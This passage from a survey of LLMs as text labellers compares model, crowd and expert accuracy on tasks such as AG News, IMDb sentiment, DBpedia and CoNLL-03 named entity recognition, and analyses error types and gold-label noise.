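| Barricade incident | 0.6% | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Bombings are easy to label because words such as "explosion" and "detonated" identify them, but "Unknown" attacks have no such words. Gemini had an F1 of 0.77 on hijackings even though the sample contained only about ten, so rarity doesn't explain the difficulty.

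Suppose a report reads, "Assailants attacked a police post. The number of casualties is not known." A strict coder might choose Unknown because the report doesn't mention a weapon, while a model might choose armed assault as the most likely explanation. Even ConfliBERT, which was trained on thousands of Unknown incidents, labelled 1,717 of the 4,328 Unknown incidents in the full test set as armed assaults.

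The prompt told the LLMs to use Unknown for vague or unclear descriptions. Meher calls the test zero-shot, but the prompt in the appendix contains five labelled examples, none of them Unknown. Those examples may have encouraged the models to name a specific attack every time.

ConfliBERT correctly labelled 2,381 incidents as Unknown, or 6.3% of the full test set. If the share is the same in the sample, the Unknown label could account for about 6 of the 14 points by which Gemini's accuracy (65.9%) fell short of ConfliBERT's (79.7%).

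This error is easy to see in the label totals. If people put 10% of a sample in the residual class and a model puts 1% there, the model isn't following the same rule. One remedy is to describe the texts that belong in the residual class. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) sorts financial news with two "junk" categories, price commentary and promotional content, so that these articles aren't labelled as real corporate events. The guidelines in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) have separate labels for texts that aren't news, items made up of several texts, and texts whose topic the annotator can't determine.

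AG News has the opposite problem, because it has no class for stories that don't fit the others. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* asked a model for the topic of a story about John Kerry's presidential campaign without giving it a list of labels. The model answered "Politics", which describes the story well but isn't one of the four classes.

### Which IMDb errors are misreadings

Sentiment has fewer competing conventions than news. *LlamBERT* (Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues, 2024) had people read the reviews that a model had apparently got wrong. The study used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to label IMDb's training reviews zero-shot, then trained RoBERTa on those labels. RoBERTa matched 94.8% of the gold labels in the test set, slightly fewer than Llama 2 did. A second RoBERTa, trained on Llama 2's labels for extra reviews and then on gold labels, reached 96.7% accuracy.

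For each RoBERTa model, people read 100 reviews on which the model's label differed from the gold label. They judged each review independently of the gold label and could choose "mixed/neutral".

| Readers' verdict | RoBERTa trained on Llama 2's labels | RoBERTa also trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 45 | 39 |
| Agreed with the gold label | 33 | 32 |
| Mixed or neutral | 22 | 29 |

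About 33% of the apparent errors were clear misreadings. In the other 67%, readers rejected the gold label or found the review mixed. If these shares hold for all of the first model's roughly 1,290 mismatches, clear misreadings would make up about 1.7% of the test reviews, compared with a measured error rate of 5.2%. The other mismatches would make up 3.5% of the test set, close to the 3.6% of labels that Chong and colleagues' workers rejected.

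These estimates are rough because the two samples share 73 reviews, so the first model's sample contains too many reviews that the other model also found hard. Csanády and colleagues conclude that the models' labels fit human sentiment better than the original labels do. Readers sided with the first model more often than with the gold labels, but the difference, 45 to 33, is small enough to be chance. RoBERTa, not Llama 2, made these errors, though the first model learned to label reviews only from Llama 2.

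Llama 2's labels differed from the gold labels on 4.6% of the training reviews. RoBERTa performed worse when trained on these labels than when trained on gold labels with the same share changed at random. The mismatches must therefore have followed some pattern in the texts, as with the human labels for AG News.

### Mixed reviews, plot summaries, sarcasm and fragments

The table lists the kinds of text that are hard for a model to label as either positive or negative. The mixed review and the short phrase are from SST-2, and the other two examples are invented.

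| Kind of text | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed review | "hardly a masterpiece, but it introduces viewers to a good charitable enterprise" | The label changes to "mixed" if the prompt offers it |
| Plot summary | "A widow returns to her village and makes peace with her sister." | Asked for the words that express an opinion, the model points to an event |
| Sarcasm | "A perfect film for anyone who finds paint drying too exciting." | The praise is for something that nobody would want |
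| Short phrase | "Light, cute and forgettable" | The label changes when the model sees the rest of the review |

Mixed or neutral reviews made up 22% to 29% of the mismatches in Csanády and colleagues' samples. That group also includes reviews that don't discuss the film and reviews that call a film so bad it's good, so the share that balances praise and criticism must be smaller.

The "masterpiece" sentence, which goes on to mention some interesting people, has a positive gold label. *ZeroTuning* (2025) reports that an LLM labelled it negative, with the explanation that the criticism mattered more than the praise. After an adjustment to how the model processes the first token of a prompt, the model labelled the sentence positive, with the explanation that the criticism was mild. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a reader can't always tell from a model's explanation whether its label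 matches the gold one.

Researchers sometimes rule out the most natural answer. A prompt in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) offers the labels positive, neutral and negative, and forbids "mixed". One of the reviews credits two drinks with a long history in Hong Kong's culture but also says, "It is so bad." Its gold label is negative. Forbidding "mixed" makes the answers easier to process, but researchers cannot tell which reviews the model would have called mixed.

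No error analysis of film reviews seems to count plot summaries separately. The closest evidence comes from *BHASA* (2023), a set of language tests for Southeast Asia, in which GPT-4 labelled 20 of 96 neutral sentences (21%) as positive. Most of the 20 were advice or plain statements. GPT-4's explanations show that it labelled advice positive because following it would be good for the reader. A model could make the same mistake with a film summary by labelling a happy ending "positive" when the reviewer hasn't said whether the film is good. Newer models may make this mistake less often.

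Sarcasm wasn't counted separately either, but the IMDb samples suggest an upper limit on how often models misread it. When a model takes a sarcastic review literally and a person recognizes the sarcasm, the person will usually agree with the gold label. Human judgment matched the gold label in only 33 of the first model's 100 sampled mismatches, so misread sarcasm that people would notice probably affected no more than about 1.7% of IMDb reviews. The true figure is likely much lower, because those 33 must also include ordinary mistakes. The limit doesn't apply to critics' one-line verdicts, which are more ironic and give the reader less context.

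The bias was clearest on short phrases. In Valdes Gonzalez's version of SST-2, GPT-4o missed about 23% of the positive items but hardly any of the negative ones. Researchers who have the full reviews can avoid much of this problem by labelling those instead of phrases.

### Neutral and extreme classes

A neutral class provides a label for texts that express little or no opinion, but it also requires a threshold for how much opinion makes a text positive or negative. In a test on Turkish texts, *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that neutral was the hardest of three classes. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of the neutral texts positive, and Magibu 11B labelled 60.8% of them positive. The two models used the neutral label for only 6.0% and 3.5% of all texts, respectively, so counting the labels would have revealed the problem.

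Larger models mislabel neutral items as positive less often. In *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), GPT-4o labelled 11.8% to 14% of neutral financial news items positive, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4.1 labelled about 14% positive when it answered without reasoning first.

The direction of the error depends on the task. LLMs labelled neutral texts positive in the Turkish, financial and Southeast Asian tests, but labelled faintly positive SST-2 phrases negative. Researchers therefore can't correct the error with a standard adjustment and need a hand-labelled sample of the texts they are studying.

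Defining the classes in the prompt can help. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini often labelled neutral tweets about science as strongly positive or negative when the prompt didn't define the sentiment categories. When the prompt did define them, GPT-4o-mini's labels for the examples printed in the paper were closer to those of a model trained on tweets.

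SST-5, the five-class version of the Stanford treebank, adds "very negative" and "very positive". Its labels are assigned by dividing the workers' average ratings into five equal bands. "Light, cute and forgettable" has an average of 0.6, which is on the border between neutral and positive, so a slightly different rating from one worker could have changed its label. In their SST-5 prompt, Cook and Song ask for the label that best matches the overall tone, but they don't specify where the borders are.

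There appears to be no published breakdown by class for a current LLM on SST-5. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) used similar classes for 50 sets of product comments. GPT-4o-mini labelled 6 of the 30 "very positive" sets as "positive". The study reports 20 errors with five classes and 5 with three, although its five-class confusion matrix allows at most 19. Most of the additional errors with five classes were probably between neighbouring classes. Such errors matter little if a researcher averages the ratings, but a lot if the aim is to count enthusiastic customers.

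Newer models still mislabel intermediate classes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) had three LLMs classify sentences as factual, mixed or the writer's opinion. Sonnet 5 matched the most common human label 71.1% of the time, Luna 66.8% and Qwen3-32B 62.7%. Their labels matched human labels fairly well on factual sentences but not on the other two classes, where each model made different errors.

### How many apparent errors are wrong gold labels

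Even a small amount of label noise can account for many of an accurate model's apparent errors. Chong and colleagues deliberately raised the label noise in IMDb to 5%. One model scored 90.1% on the noisy test labels and 94.2% on labels they assumed to be clean, so about four in ten of its apparent errors came from the noise.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in the gold labels of four datasets. These labels record whether a text is consistent with its source, such as a summary with the original article, rather than its topic or sentiment. Four LLMs (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) each labelled 160 test items per dataset, using four prompts for every item, and the researchers averaged the probabilities to get one label per item.

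Two of the researchers then acted as experts and judged every item where this combined label differed from the gold label. They worked separately without seeing either label, then discussed the items they disagreed on. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Dataset | Type of text | LLM label differed from gold | Experts rejected the gold label | Share of differences |
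|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| All four | | 182 | 84 | 46% |

Nearly half of the apparent errors were errors in the gold labels. In one case, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the gold label for the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" is "inconsistent".

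The LLMs' confidence helped find these cases. When the combined label had a probability above 95%, the experts sided with it more than two thirds of the time.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. The accuracy of DeBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on labels from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%, and the model dropped from second place to eighth out of nine on the study's ranking measure. It had probably learned some of the datasets' errors, and answers that repeated them counted as correct until the experts corrected the labels. Another fine-tuned encoder, which had first trained on a similar task, stayed at 87%.

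The design favours the LLMs, however, because the experts read only the items on which the combined label and the gold label differed. They could not catch errors that both labels shared, so their corrections could only raise the combined label's score. It matched 458 of the 640 gold labels (72%) before the corrections and 542 (85%) afterwards. If 5% of the 458 matching labels were also wrong, the combined label would be right on about 519 items (81%). The experts could have estimated the size of this effect by also reading a random sample of the matching items.

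The experts' judgements were also uncertain. Before discussion, they agreed on 75.7% of the items they judged, with a kappa of 0.49. Audit results can also depend heavily on who checks the labels. In the IMDb audits, Chong and colleagues' better-screened workers accepted 249 of the 725 gold labels that Northcutt and colleagues' workers had rejected.

The problem is much worse if a model judges its own disagreements with the gold labels. Suppose a model matches 900 of 1,000 gold labels and then decides that it was right about the other 100. Its corrected score is 100%, even if some of its labels are wrong. Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may well make the same ones. Chong and colleagues warn against using a model to clean a test set that will be used to compare models, because the cleaning may favour the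 models most similar to the one that did it.

*DiPT* flagged the Sci/Tech label on the Charles Schwab story and supplied Business as the replacement. If the original label reflects a news source's filing habits, replacing it changes what the dataset measures, from how news sources categorised stories to how a model would categorise them, even though most readers would probably accept the new label.

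The 46% from Nahum and colleagues' study can't be applied to AG News, because whether a summary contradicts an article usually has a right answer, while a story about Google's shares can belong in two classes. The IMDb samples are a closer guide for sentiment. In those, readers sided with the model in 39 to 45 of every 100 mismatches. There appears to be no comparable study in which people reread the AG News stories where a current LLM disagreed with the label.

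## Entity types, from DBpedia classes to names in running text

A topic or sentiment label applies to a whole text, but an entity type applies to one thing the text mentions, such as a person, a company or a river. A labeller may therefore have to find the words that name the thing before choosing its type. Researchers use "entity typing" for tasks with and without this extra step, although scores on the two differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 of 98.8 on DBpedia-14 comes from the easiest version of the task.

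### Three tasks and one football report

In DBpedia-14, the model receives an encyclopedia abstract about one thing and picks one of 14 classes. An abstract about the French footballer Jocelyn Angloma would probably say so in its first sentence, and the label would be "athlete". The model makes a single decision, so its only possible error is choosing the wrong class.

In the second task, the model reads a sentence with a name already marked and chooses the type that the name has in that sentence. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, use the fragment "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma" (the misspelling comes from the dataset). If the marked name is "Inter", the right type is organisation, because Inter is a football club. The fragment doesn't state this, so the model has to know the club or infer it from "defender".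 A labeller who did neither might mistake Inter for a place.

In the third task, named entity recognition (NER), nothing in the fragment is marked, so the model must find the names as well as type them. The fragment comes from CoNLL-03, a widely used collection of Reuters news stories with four entity types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. The gold labels are organisation for "Inter", miscellaneous for "French" and person for "Joceyln Angloma". The fragment's nine words contain 45 possible spans of one or more consecutive words, and only these three are names.

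NER scoring normally counts a name as correct only if its first word, last word and type all match the gold label, with no credit for a partial match. The table lists errors that Zhan and colleagues illustrate with this fragment, and the F1 score each would produce if the model made no other errors.

| Error | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | "Inter" as a location | 0.67 |
| Type not on the list | "Joceyln Angloma" as a "player" | 0.67 |
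| Boundary too wide | "defender Joceyln Angloma" as a person | 0.67 |
| Boundary too narrow | "Angloma" as a person | 0.67 |
| Missed name | "French" left out | 0.80 |
| Ordinary word taken for a name | "suspended" as miscellaneous | 0.86 |
| Name not in the text | "Milan" added as an organisation | 0.86 |

A wrong boundary lowers the score more than leaving the name out, because it counts as two errors, an invented name and a missed one. "Defender Joceyln Angloma" would be just as useful to someone who only wants to know which players a story mentions, but someone matching names against a database might not find the record.

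Errors in these steps also compound. If a model found 95% of the names, marked 95% of their boundaries correctly and gave 95% of them the right type, and these errors were independent, it would get only 86% of the names entirely right.

### Where the DBpedia classes collide

The opening sentence of a DBpedia abstract usually states what the entity is, but often without using any of the 14 class names. The model has to map "moth" to animal and "quarterly journal" to written work. A few descriptions fit two classes. A hotel could be a company or a building, and a poet who became a minister could be an artist or an office holder.

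Both collisions occur in published results, but they are small. *WC-SBERT* (2023) includes two complete confusion matrices for the 70,000 test abstracts, 5,000 per class. They come from a small model, not an LLM, that converts each abstract and each label into a list of numbers and picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the abstract's. Accuracy was 74.2% in the first run, where the labels were little more than class names, and 87.5% in the second, where each label had a short description.

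| Gold class | Assigned class | Errors with names only | Errors with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Plant | 2,944 | 382 |
| Artist | Album | 2,254 | 710 |
| Building | Village | 1,376 | 207 |
| Written work | Film | 1,293 | 645 |
| Means of transportation | Company | 1,088 | 75 |
| Artist | Written work | 764 | 937 |
| Company | Means of transportation | 517 | 607 |
| Written work | Company | 264 | 584 |
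| Company | Building | 118 | 224 |
| Building | Company | 79 | 91 |
| Office holder | Artist | 44 | 80 |
| Artist | Office holder | 18 | 37 |

With descriptions, confusions between companies and buildings made up 315 of the 8,777 errors (3.6%), counting both directions, and confusions between artists and office holders made up 117 (1.3%). The model much more often confused makers with the things they make, such as artists with albums and companies with vehicles. This is expected of a method based on similarity, since an abstract about a singer may consist mostly of album titles. An LLM should be much less likely to answer "album" after reading "is a singer" in the first line, so the table is a better guide to which classes share vocabulary than to how often an LLM confuses them.

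Still, the same classes seem to be difficult for LLMs. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) gave four LLMs 2,000 DBpedia abstracts and reworded the instruction 30 times to see whether the labels changed. Llama 3 70B changed its labels most on artists, buildings, animals and written works, the same four classes on which the similarity model was least accurate without descriptions. Two lists of four classes out of fourteen would match by chance about one time in a thousand.

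Descriptions helped the similarity model but lowered Llama 3's F1. Averaged over the 30 wordings, it fell from 0.948 with a plain list of classes to 0.740 with a detailed description of each class. One example per class also lowered it, to 0.827. The descriptions raised the F1 of Mixtral, another open-weight model, from 0.804 to 0.862.

Errica and colleagues also measured how similar the labels were for pairs of abstracts from the same class, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 scored 0.90 with the descriptions, but would have scored about 0.6 or lower if its errors had been spread evenly over the classes. It must have mislabelled a few classes almost entirely and got the others nearly all right. A misleading description could have caused this. So could a class name that the model kept writing in a form the program didn't accept, because the researchers counted invalid answers as a separate "N/A"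 class.

### Right class, wrong name

FutureSearch, a company that sells LLM labelling, tested an LLM on 200 DBpedia-14 abstracts. *LLM-Powered Data Labeling* reports that the run took 4.7 minutes and cost $3.35. Strict accuracy, which required the exact class name, was 96.0%, so eight labels didn't match. Five of the eight were spelling variants, such as "WrittenWork" for "Written Work", rather than wrong judgements. Once FutureSearch mapped these to the right classes, accuracy was 98.5%.

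FutureSearch counts the other three as genuine errors, but even those look more like naming errors than misreadings. The model labelled a village "Settlement", an educational institution "University" and an artist "Writer", none of which is on the list of 14 classes. A university is an educational institution, and the description of "artist" in *WC-SBERT* includes writers. A more generous mapping would raise the score to 200 out of 200. However, if the model had kept to the list, it might have chosen "Written work" for the writer.

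The published settings restrict answers to the 14 names, so it isn't clear how "Settlement" appeared as an answer. With a sample of only 200, three errors are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 96% to over 99%. The company was also testing its own product, which gave it a reason to publish a good run.

FutureSearch's *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning* reports a longer experiment, in which a smaller, cheaper model matched 96.1% of the gold labels on average over ten runs of 200 abstracts. The abstracts were probably harder than average, because a simple classifier picked the ones it was least certain about. The published code treats any answer outside the list as wrong, so naming errors may account for part of the remaining 3.9%.

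FutureSearch calls the gold labels "human annotation" in both write-ups, although they are metadata labels. The Hugging Face page for a widely used copy of *DBpedia* lists them as machine-generated.

Naming errors are more common when the list of types is longer or the instructions are looser. *Wiki-TabNER* (2024) asked LLMs to find and type the entities in Wikipedia tables. A GPT model typed "Football" as "Sports", although the list included "Activity" but not "Sports". It also invented types such as "Founded" and "Schools included", which look like column headings. Llama 2 used 123 types with no examples and 54 with three examples chosen for their similarity to the table.

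Some answers outside the permitted set are easy to map, such as "Sports" to "Activity", but others, such as "Founded", aren't types of things. A researcher should therefore list all such answers and decide which have only one possible counterpart before mapping any names. Numeric codes avoid spelling variants, but a wrong digit gives no clue to the intended class.

### Names whose type depends on the sentence

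Unlike an abstract, which describes one thing, a name in a news story can refer to different things. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) examines 12 errors an LLM made when matching names to database entries. Seven came from assigning the name to the wrong class. For example, in a sentence about an advertisement for a golf tournament on Fox Sports, the model took Fox Sports for a television programme instead of a channel.

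The model made the other five errors because it overlooked a clue. In "Tiger lost the US Open", the first word suggests Tiger Woods and therefore golf, but the model chose the tennis tournament. The study suggests that models with better reasoning could avoid such errors, and a current model probably would.

Better reasoning can't fix inconsistent classes in the database. The same study found the Supreme Court of Florida classed as an organisation and the Supreme Court of California as a building. A court is both, and so are many museums, airports and ministries. The overlap between companies and buildings, a minor problem in DBpedia-14, is therefore harder to avoid in news, where a ministry can be an organisation in one sentence and a building in the next.

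*OntoKG* (2026) shows that careful annotators also disagree about such names. It compares two versions of the CoNLL-03 labels with the types in Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of facts. The versions are AIDA-YAGO, which links the names to Wikipedia articles, and CleanCoNLL, a 2023 revision that corrected many of the original labels. Wikidata supported CleanCoNLL's correction in 180 cases. The paper classes 23 others as CleanCoNLL errors, mostly because airports, mines, museums, ports and government buildings had been changed from locations to organisations.

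Another 54 cases, including central banks, had no clear answer, because NER and the database classify things by different criteria. The judgement on the 23 is debatable for the same reason. Wikidata gives an airport the same type everywhere, but in a sentence like "The airport has hired 200 guards", the name refers to an organisation. A researcher who wants consistent counts might prefer the database's approach, while one who wants to know who did what would prefer the type that fits the sentence.

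These disputed cases are few in a corpus with more than 15,000 names, so they can explain only a small part of an LLM's errors on it.

LLMs can mislabel or miss people's names that resemble something else. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested LLMs on personal names chosen for their ambiguity. Of the names that could also belong to organisations, a model labelled 54% as organisations in one test and 9% in another. Of the names that could also belong to bacteria, the model missed 64% altogether in one test. Ordinary names are much easier, but a company using an LLM to remove personal names from its records needs it to catch the unusual ones too.

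### Experts, crowd workers and GPT-3.5 on the same sentences

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares several ways of labelling the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-03. Its reference is CleanCoNLL, which marks 9,685 names in these sentences. The paper measures noise as 100 minus the F1 score for whole names, so missed and invented names count as well as wrong types.

The original experts' labels had 5.5% noise, compared with 36.6% for majority-vote labels from 47 crowd workers and 45.6% for labels from GPT-3.5. Merdjanovska and colleagues also calculated a best case for the crowd by using the correct label whenever at least one worker had given it, which reduced the noise to 15.3%.

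The table adds precision and recall, calculated from the counts in the study. The last four columns divide each method's errors by kind.

| Labels | Noise | Precision | Recall | Missed name | Not a name | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 5.5% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Crowd, best case | 15.3% | 90.1% | 80.0% | 59.6% | 8.7% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
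| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 74.5% | 55.3% | 61.9% | 10.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 22.5% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 3.7% |

GPT-3.5 got slightly more of the names right than the crowd did, but about half of the labels it assigned were wrong. The reference has 9,685 names. GPT-3.5 labelled 11,349, mainly because it mistook ordinary nouns for names, while the crowd labelled 7,188. A project that needs to find as many names as possible could start with GPT-3.5's labels and have people delete the false ones, which is usually quicker than searching for missed names.

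A much simpler method, looking words up in Wikidata and in lists of names, beat both with 31.3% noise in its labels. It works well for news because many of the people and places mentioned are well known.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. CleanCoNLL changed about 7% of their labels and kept the rest, so any expert error it missed counts as correct. The experts also applied the dataset's own rules, which the crowd workers and GPT-3.5 had much less opportunity to learn. GPT-3.5 saw only one labelled sentence, repeated in every prompt mainly to show the output format.

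The 45.6% comes from one old model with one prompt. *DE-NER* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) also tested GPT-3.5 on CoNLL-03 and measured an average F1 of 70.6 with no examples, compared with 54.4 in the NOISEBENCH data. The two tests used different gold labels and probably different sentences, but the original and corrected gold labels differ by only 5.5 points, so much of the 16-point gap must come from the prompt or the model version.

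### From GPT-3 to the tests of 2026

The contrast between easy and hard labelling tasks was already clear with GPT-3. In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) used it to label phrases from SST-2 and sentences about artificial intelligence from the NER dataset CrossNER. They then trained BERT on the labels and tested it on human-labelled items. On SST-2, BERT scored 87.8 when trained on 3,000 GPT-3 labels and 88.5 when trained on human labels for the same phrases. On CrossNER, with 100 training sentences, it scored 23.1 with GPT-3's labels and 42.0 with human labels.

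The score of 23.1 reflects both GPT-3's errors and BERT's difficulty in learning from 100 badly labelled sentences. GPT-3 scored 46.7 when it labelled the test sentences directly, slightly more than BERT achieved with human labels. Its direct score on SST-2 was 95.8.

CrossNER's AI sentences have 14 types, the same number as DBpedia-14, so the number of labels can't explain the low score. Zhang and colleagues chose DBpedia classes that don't overlap, whereas the CrossNER types include overlapping pairs such as researcher and person, university and organisation, and country and location. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-3 sometimes gave one name different types in response to different prompts, so they had to add another prompt to choose between them. They attribute the poor results to names of the wrong type and misplaced boundaries.

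GPT-3 also lost most of its price advantage when the task was finding names. Ding and colleagues asked about each type separately, so labelling 100 sentences cost $15.39, compared with an estimated $17 to $43 for people. Each sentence cost about 15 cents, roughly 40 times as much as an SST-2 phrase. Models are now far cheaper, but asking about each type separately still multiplies the cost.

Newer tests show a large gap between prompted models and models trained on the dataset's labels. Zhang and Liu report an average F1 of 75.5 for GPT-4o-mini on CoNLL-03 with a plain zero-shot prompt. Zhan and colleagues list 91.7 for BERT fine-tuned on the dataset, and 93.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, an LLM they fine-tuned themselves. The corrected labels would score only about 94.5 against the original ones, so 93.9 is close to the most a labeller can score without repeating the dataset's mistakes.

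Zhan and colleagues also include a "zero-shot" score of 90.0 for GPT-3, taken from earlier work. This is nearly 20 points higher than GPT-3.5's score in Zhang and Liu's test. The GPT-3 prompts probably contained similar labelled sentences, which would mean the score is not a zero-shot result.

The gap between prompting and training is at least 16 points here, compared with about three on AG News for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the difference is due to the models, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Neither study tests the strongest LLMs of 2026 on this task, so the current gap could be much smaller.

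Biomedical text is harder still. On GENIA, a set of research abstracts with five entity types such as protein and DNA, GPT-3.5 scored 47.7 with a plain prompt, while the LLMs that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned averaged about 79 with the best output format. One name in GENIA can also contain another. "Myeloid PU.1 binding site" names a stretch of DNA, and "PU.1" inside it names a protein, so a model that gives each word only one label can't get both right.

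### Which names the models get wrong

Zhang and Liu's scores for each type show where GPT-3.5 lost points on CoNLL-03. Zhang and Liu also tried using a small model trained to ask questions about doubtful names. GPT-3.5 answers the questions from the sentence, then labels the sentence again. The table gives F1 with a plain prompt and after four rounds of questions. WikiGold is a set of Wikipedia text with the same four types as CoNLL-03.

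| Type | CoNLL-03, plain prompt | CoNLL-03, after questions | WikiGold, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 91.2 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| Location | 72.1 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| Organisation | 58.9 | 65.1 | 69.5 |
| Miscellaneous | 21.2 | 49.1 | 36.1 |
| Average | 70.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |

GPT-3.5 was very accurate at finding and labelling people, and did worst on the miscellaneous class. Like "World" in AG News, the name "miscellaneous" doesn't make clear what the class contains. CoNLL-03 uses it for words derived from names, such as "French". A labeller who doesn't know this rule will tend to label "French" as a location, which lowers the scores for both classes.

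Many labellers make that mistake. *Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that LLMs often labelled words such as "Chinese" and "British" as locations. Merdjanovska and colleagues show crowd workers giving "Swiss" the same wrong label. Even the fine-tuned Llama labelled "Permian" as a location in a report on Permian cash prices. The error comes from a convention that can't be guessed from the class name, but one sentence in the prompt could state it.

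The miscellaneous score rose by 28 points only because Zhang and Liu had trained the small model to ask better questions. They trained it without gold labels, using only those of its own dialogues that led to the labels most runs agreed on. Without that training, two rounds of questions raised the score to 42, but with four rounds it was about 20, no better than with the plain prompt. The untrained model's results varied by several points between runs. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, two rounds of questions from the trained model raised the average over all types by only 0.7 points.

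Training on the dataset changes which errors remain. Zhan and colleagues classified the errors of the fine-tuned Llama and of BERT-MRC, a fine-tuned encoder. The figures for boundary errors are the remainder after subtracting the other kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Llama 3.1 8B | BERT-MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Not a name in the gold labels | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong boundary | 22.9% | 14.4% |
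| Missed name | 13.7% | 45.5% |

The encoder mostly missed names, while Llama more often labelled too much. GPT-3.5 also labelled too much in the NOISEBENCH data, so this may be a general tendency of LLMs. But some of the extra names could be right. In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a sentence about a contract to play for New South Wales, Llama labelled "Super 12" as "miscellaneous". The term is not in the gold labels, and the study counts Llama's label as an error. But Super 12 was a rugby competition, so many readers would call it a name.

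LLMs often assign the wrong type to a name because of what they know about it. *Financial Named Entity Recognition* found LLMs labelling "iPhone" and "Google Maps" as organisations because of the companies behind them. It also found them labelling general words such as "automakers" and "universities" as if they named particular organisations. A rule that products aren't companies would cover the first error, and a rule that a name must refer to one particular thing would cover the second.

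Boundary errors depend partly on the output format. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight LLMs with each of five formats. The models' average F1 on CoNLL-03 was 93.6 when they copied the sentence and put brackets around the names, but 61.6 when they had to give the position of each name's first and last character. The training sentences were the same, so the 32-point loss came from counting characters, not from failing to recognise names. A program can find the positions afterwards by searching the sentence for the copied names.

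## Tests that compare models directly with paid annotators

A direct comparison gives people and models the same texts and instructions. The result depends on which people took part, who decided the right answers, and how often two people agree. In the studies below, some human annotators were paid crowd workers or assistants, but others were students earning course credit or researchers coding their own data.

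### ChatGPT and crowd workers in 2023

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is the best-known test. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, the screening of posts on social media. The simplest task was to decide whether a text was relevant to content moderation or, for tweets by members of the US Congress, to politics. Other tasks were to assign one of six topics, identify the author's stance on a US internet law, decide whether the text presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and identify which of fourteen policy frames it used.

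Three political science students trained by the researchers supplied the reference labels. The crowd workers were Americans on Mechanical Turk with Amazon's "Masters" status and an approval rate above 90%. The crowd workers and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, received the instructions written for the students. On average across the tasks, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers and cost about a thirtieth as much.

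| Labellers | How often two labels for the same text agreed |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 56% |
| Trained students | 79% |
| ChatGPT, temperature 1 | 91% |
| ChatGPT, temperature 0.2 | 97% |

The ChatGPT rows compare two runs of one model, so they measure consistency, not accuracy.

The result doesn't mean that ChatGPT matched the students. Gilardi and colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts that two students had labelled identically, so each student's accuracy on those texts is 100% by definition. To estimate how often ChatGPT would agree with one student on all the texts, let p be the share of texts on which two students agree, a the model's accuracy on those texts, and b the share of the remaining texts on which the model sides with one of the two students:

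average agreement with one student = p × a + (1 − p) × b / 2

With two labels, b is 1, because when two students disagree, the model's label must match one of theirs. ChatGPT's accuracy on the relevance tasks ranged from 59% to 83%. If p is 0.79, it would have agreed with a typical student on 57% to 76% of texts. To reach the 79% agreement between two students, it would have needed an accuracy of about 87%. The 79% is an average over all tasks, and people usually agree more when there are only two labels, so the accuracy needed was probably higher.

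ChatGPT did worst on tweets from January 2023, where it often misjudged posts about the suspension of particular users. The researchers blame the lack of examples in the prompt. The tests left out some of the hardest tasks, labeling news articles by stance, topic and policy frame, because attempts to have people do them had failed and left no reference labels.

When a model beats crowd workers, the result may reflect the workers' poor labeling more than the model's ability. Careless crowd workers had distorted an earlier check of the IMDb labels, and the 56% agreement here suggests that some of these workers were careless too.

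A model can also beat experts when the right answers don't come from experts. In *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) had GPT-4 guess politicians' parties from single tweets. It was 93.4% accurate on US politicians, more accurate than the experts. Both were scored against the politicians' actual parties. This task is more like guessing a star rating from a film review than applying a researcher's codebook.

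### Students, experts and four models on Spanish news

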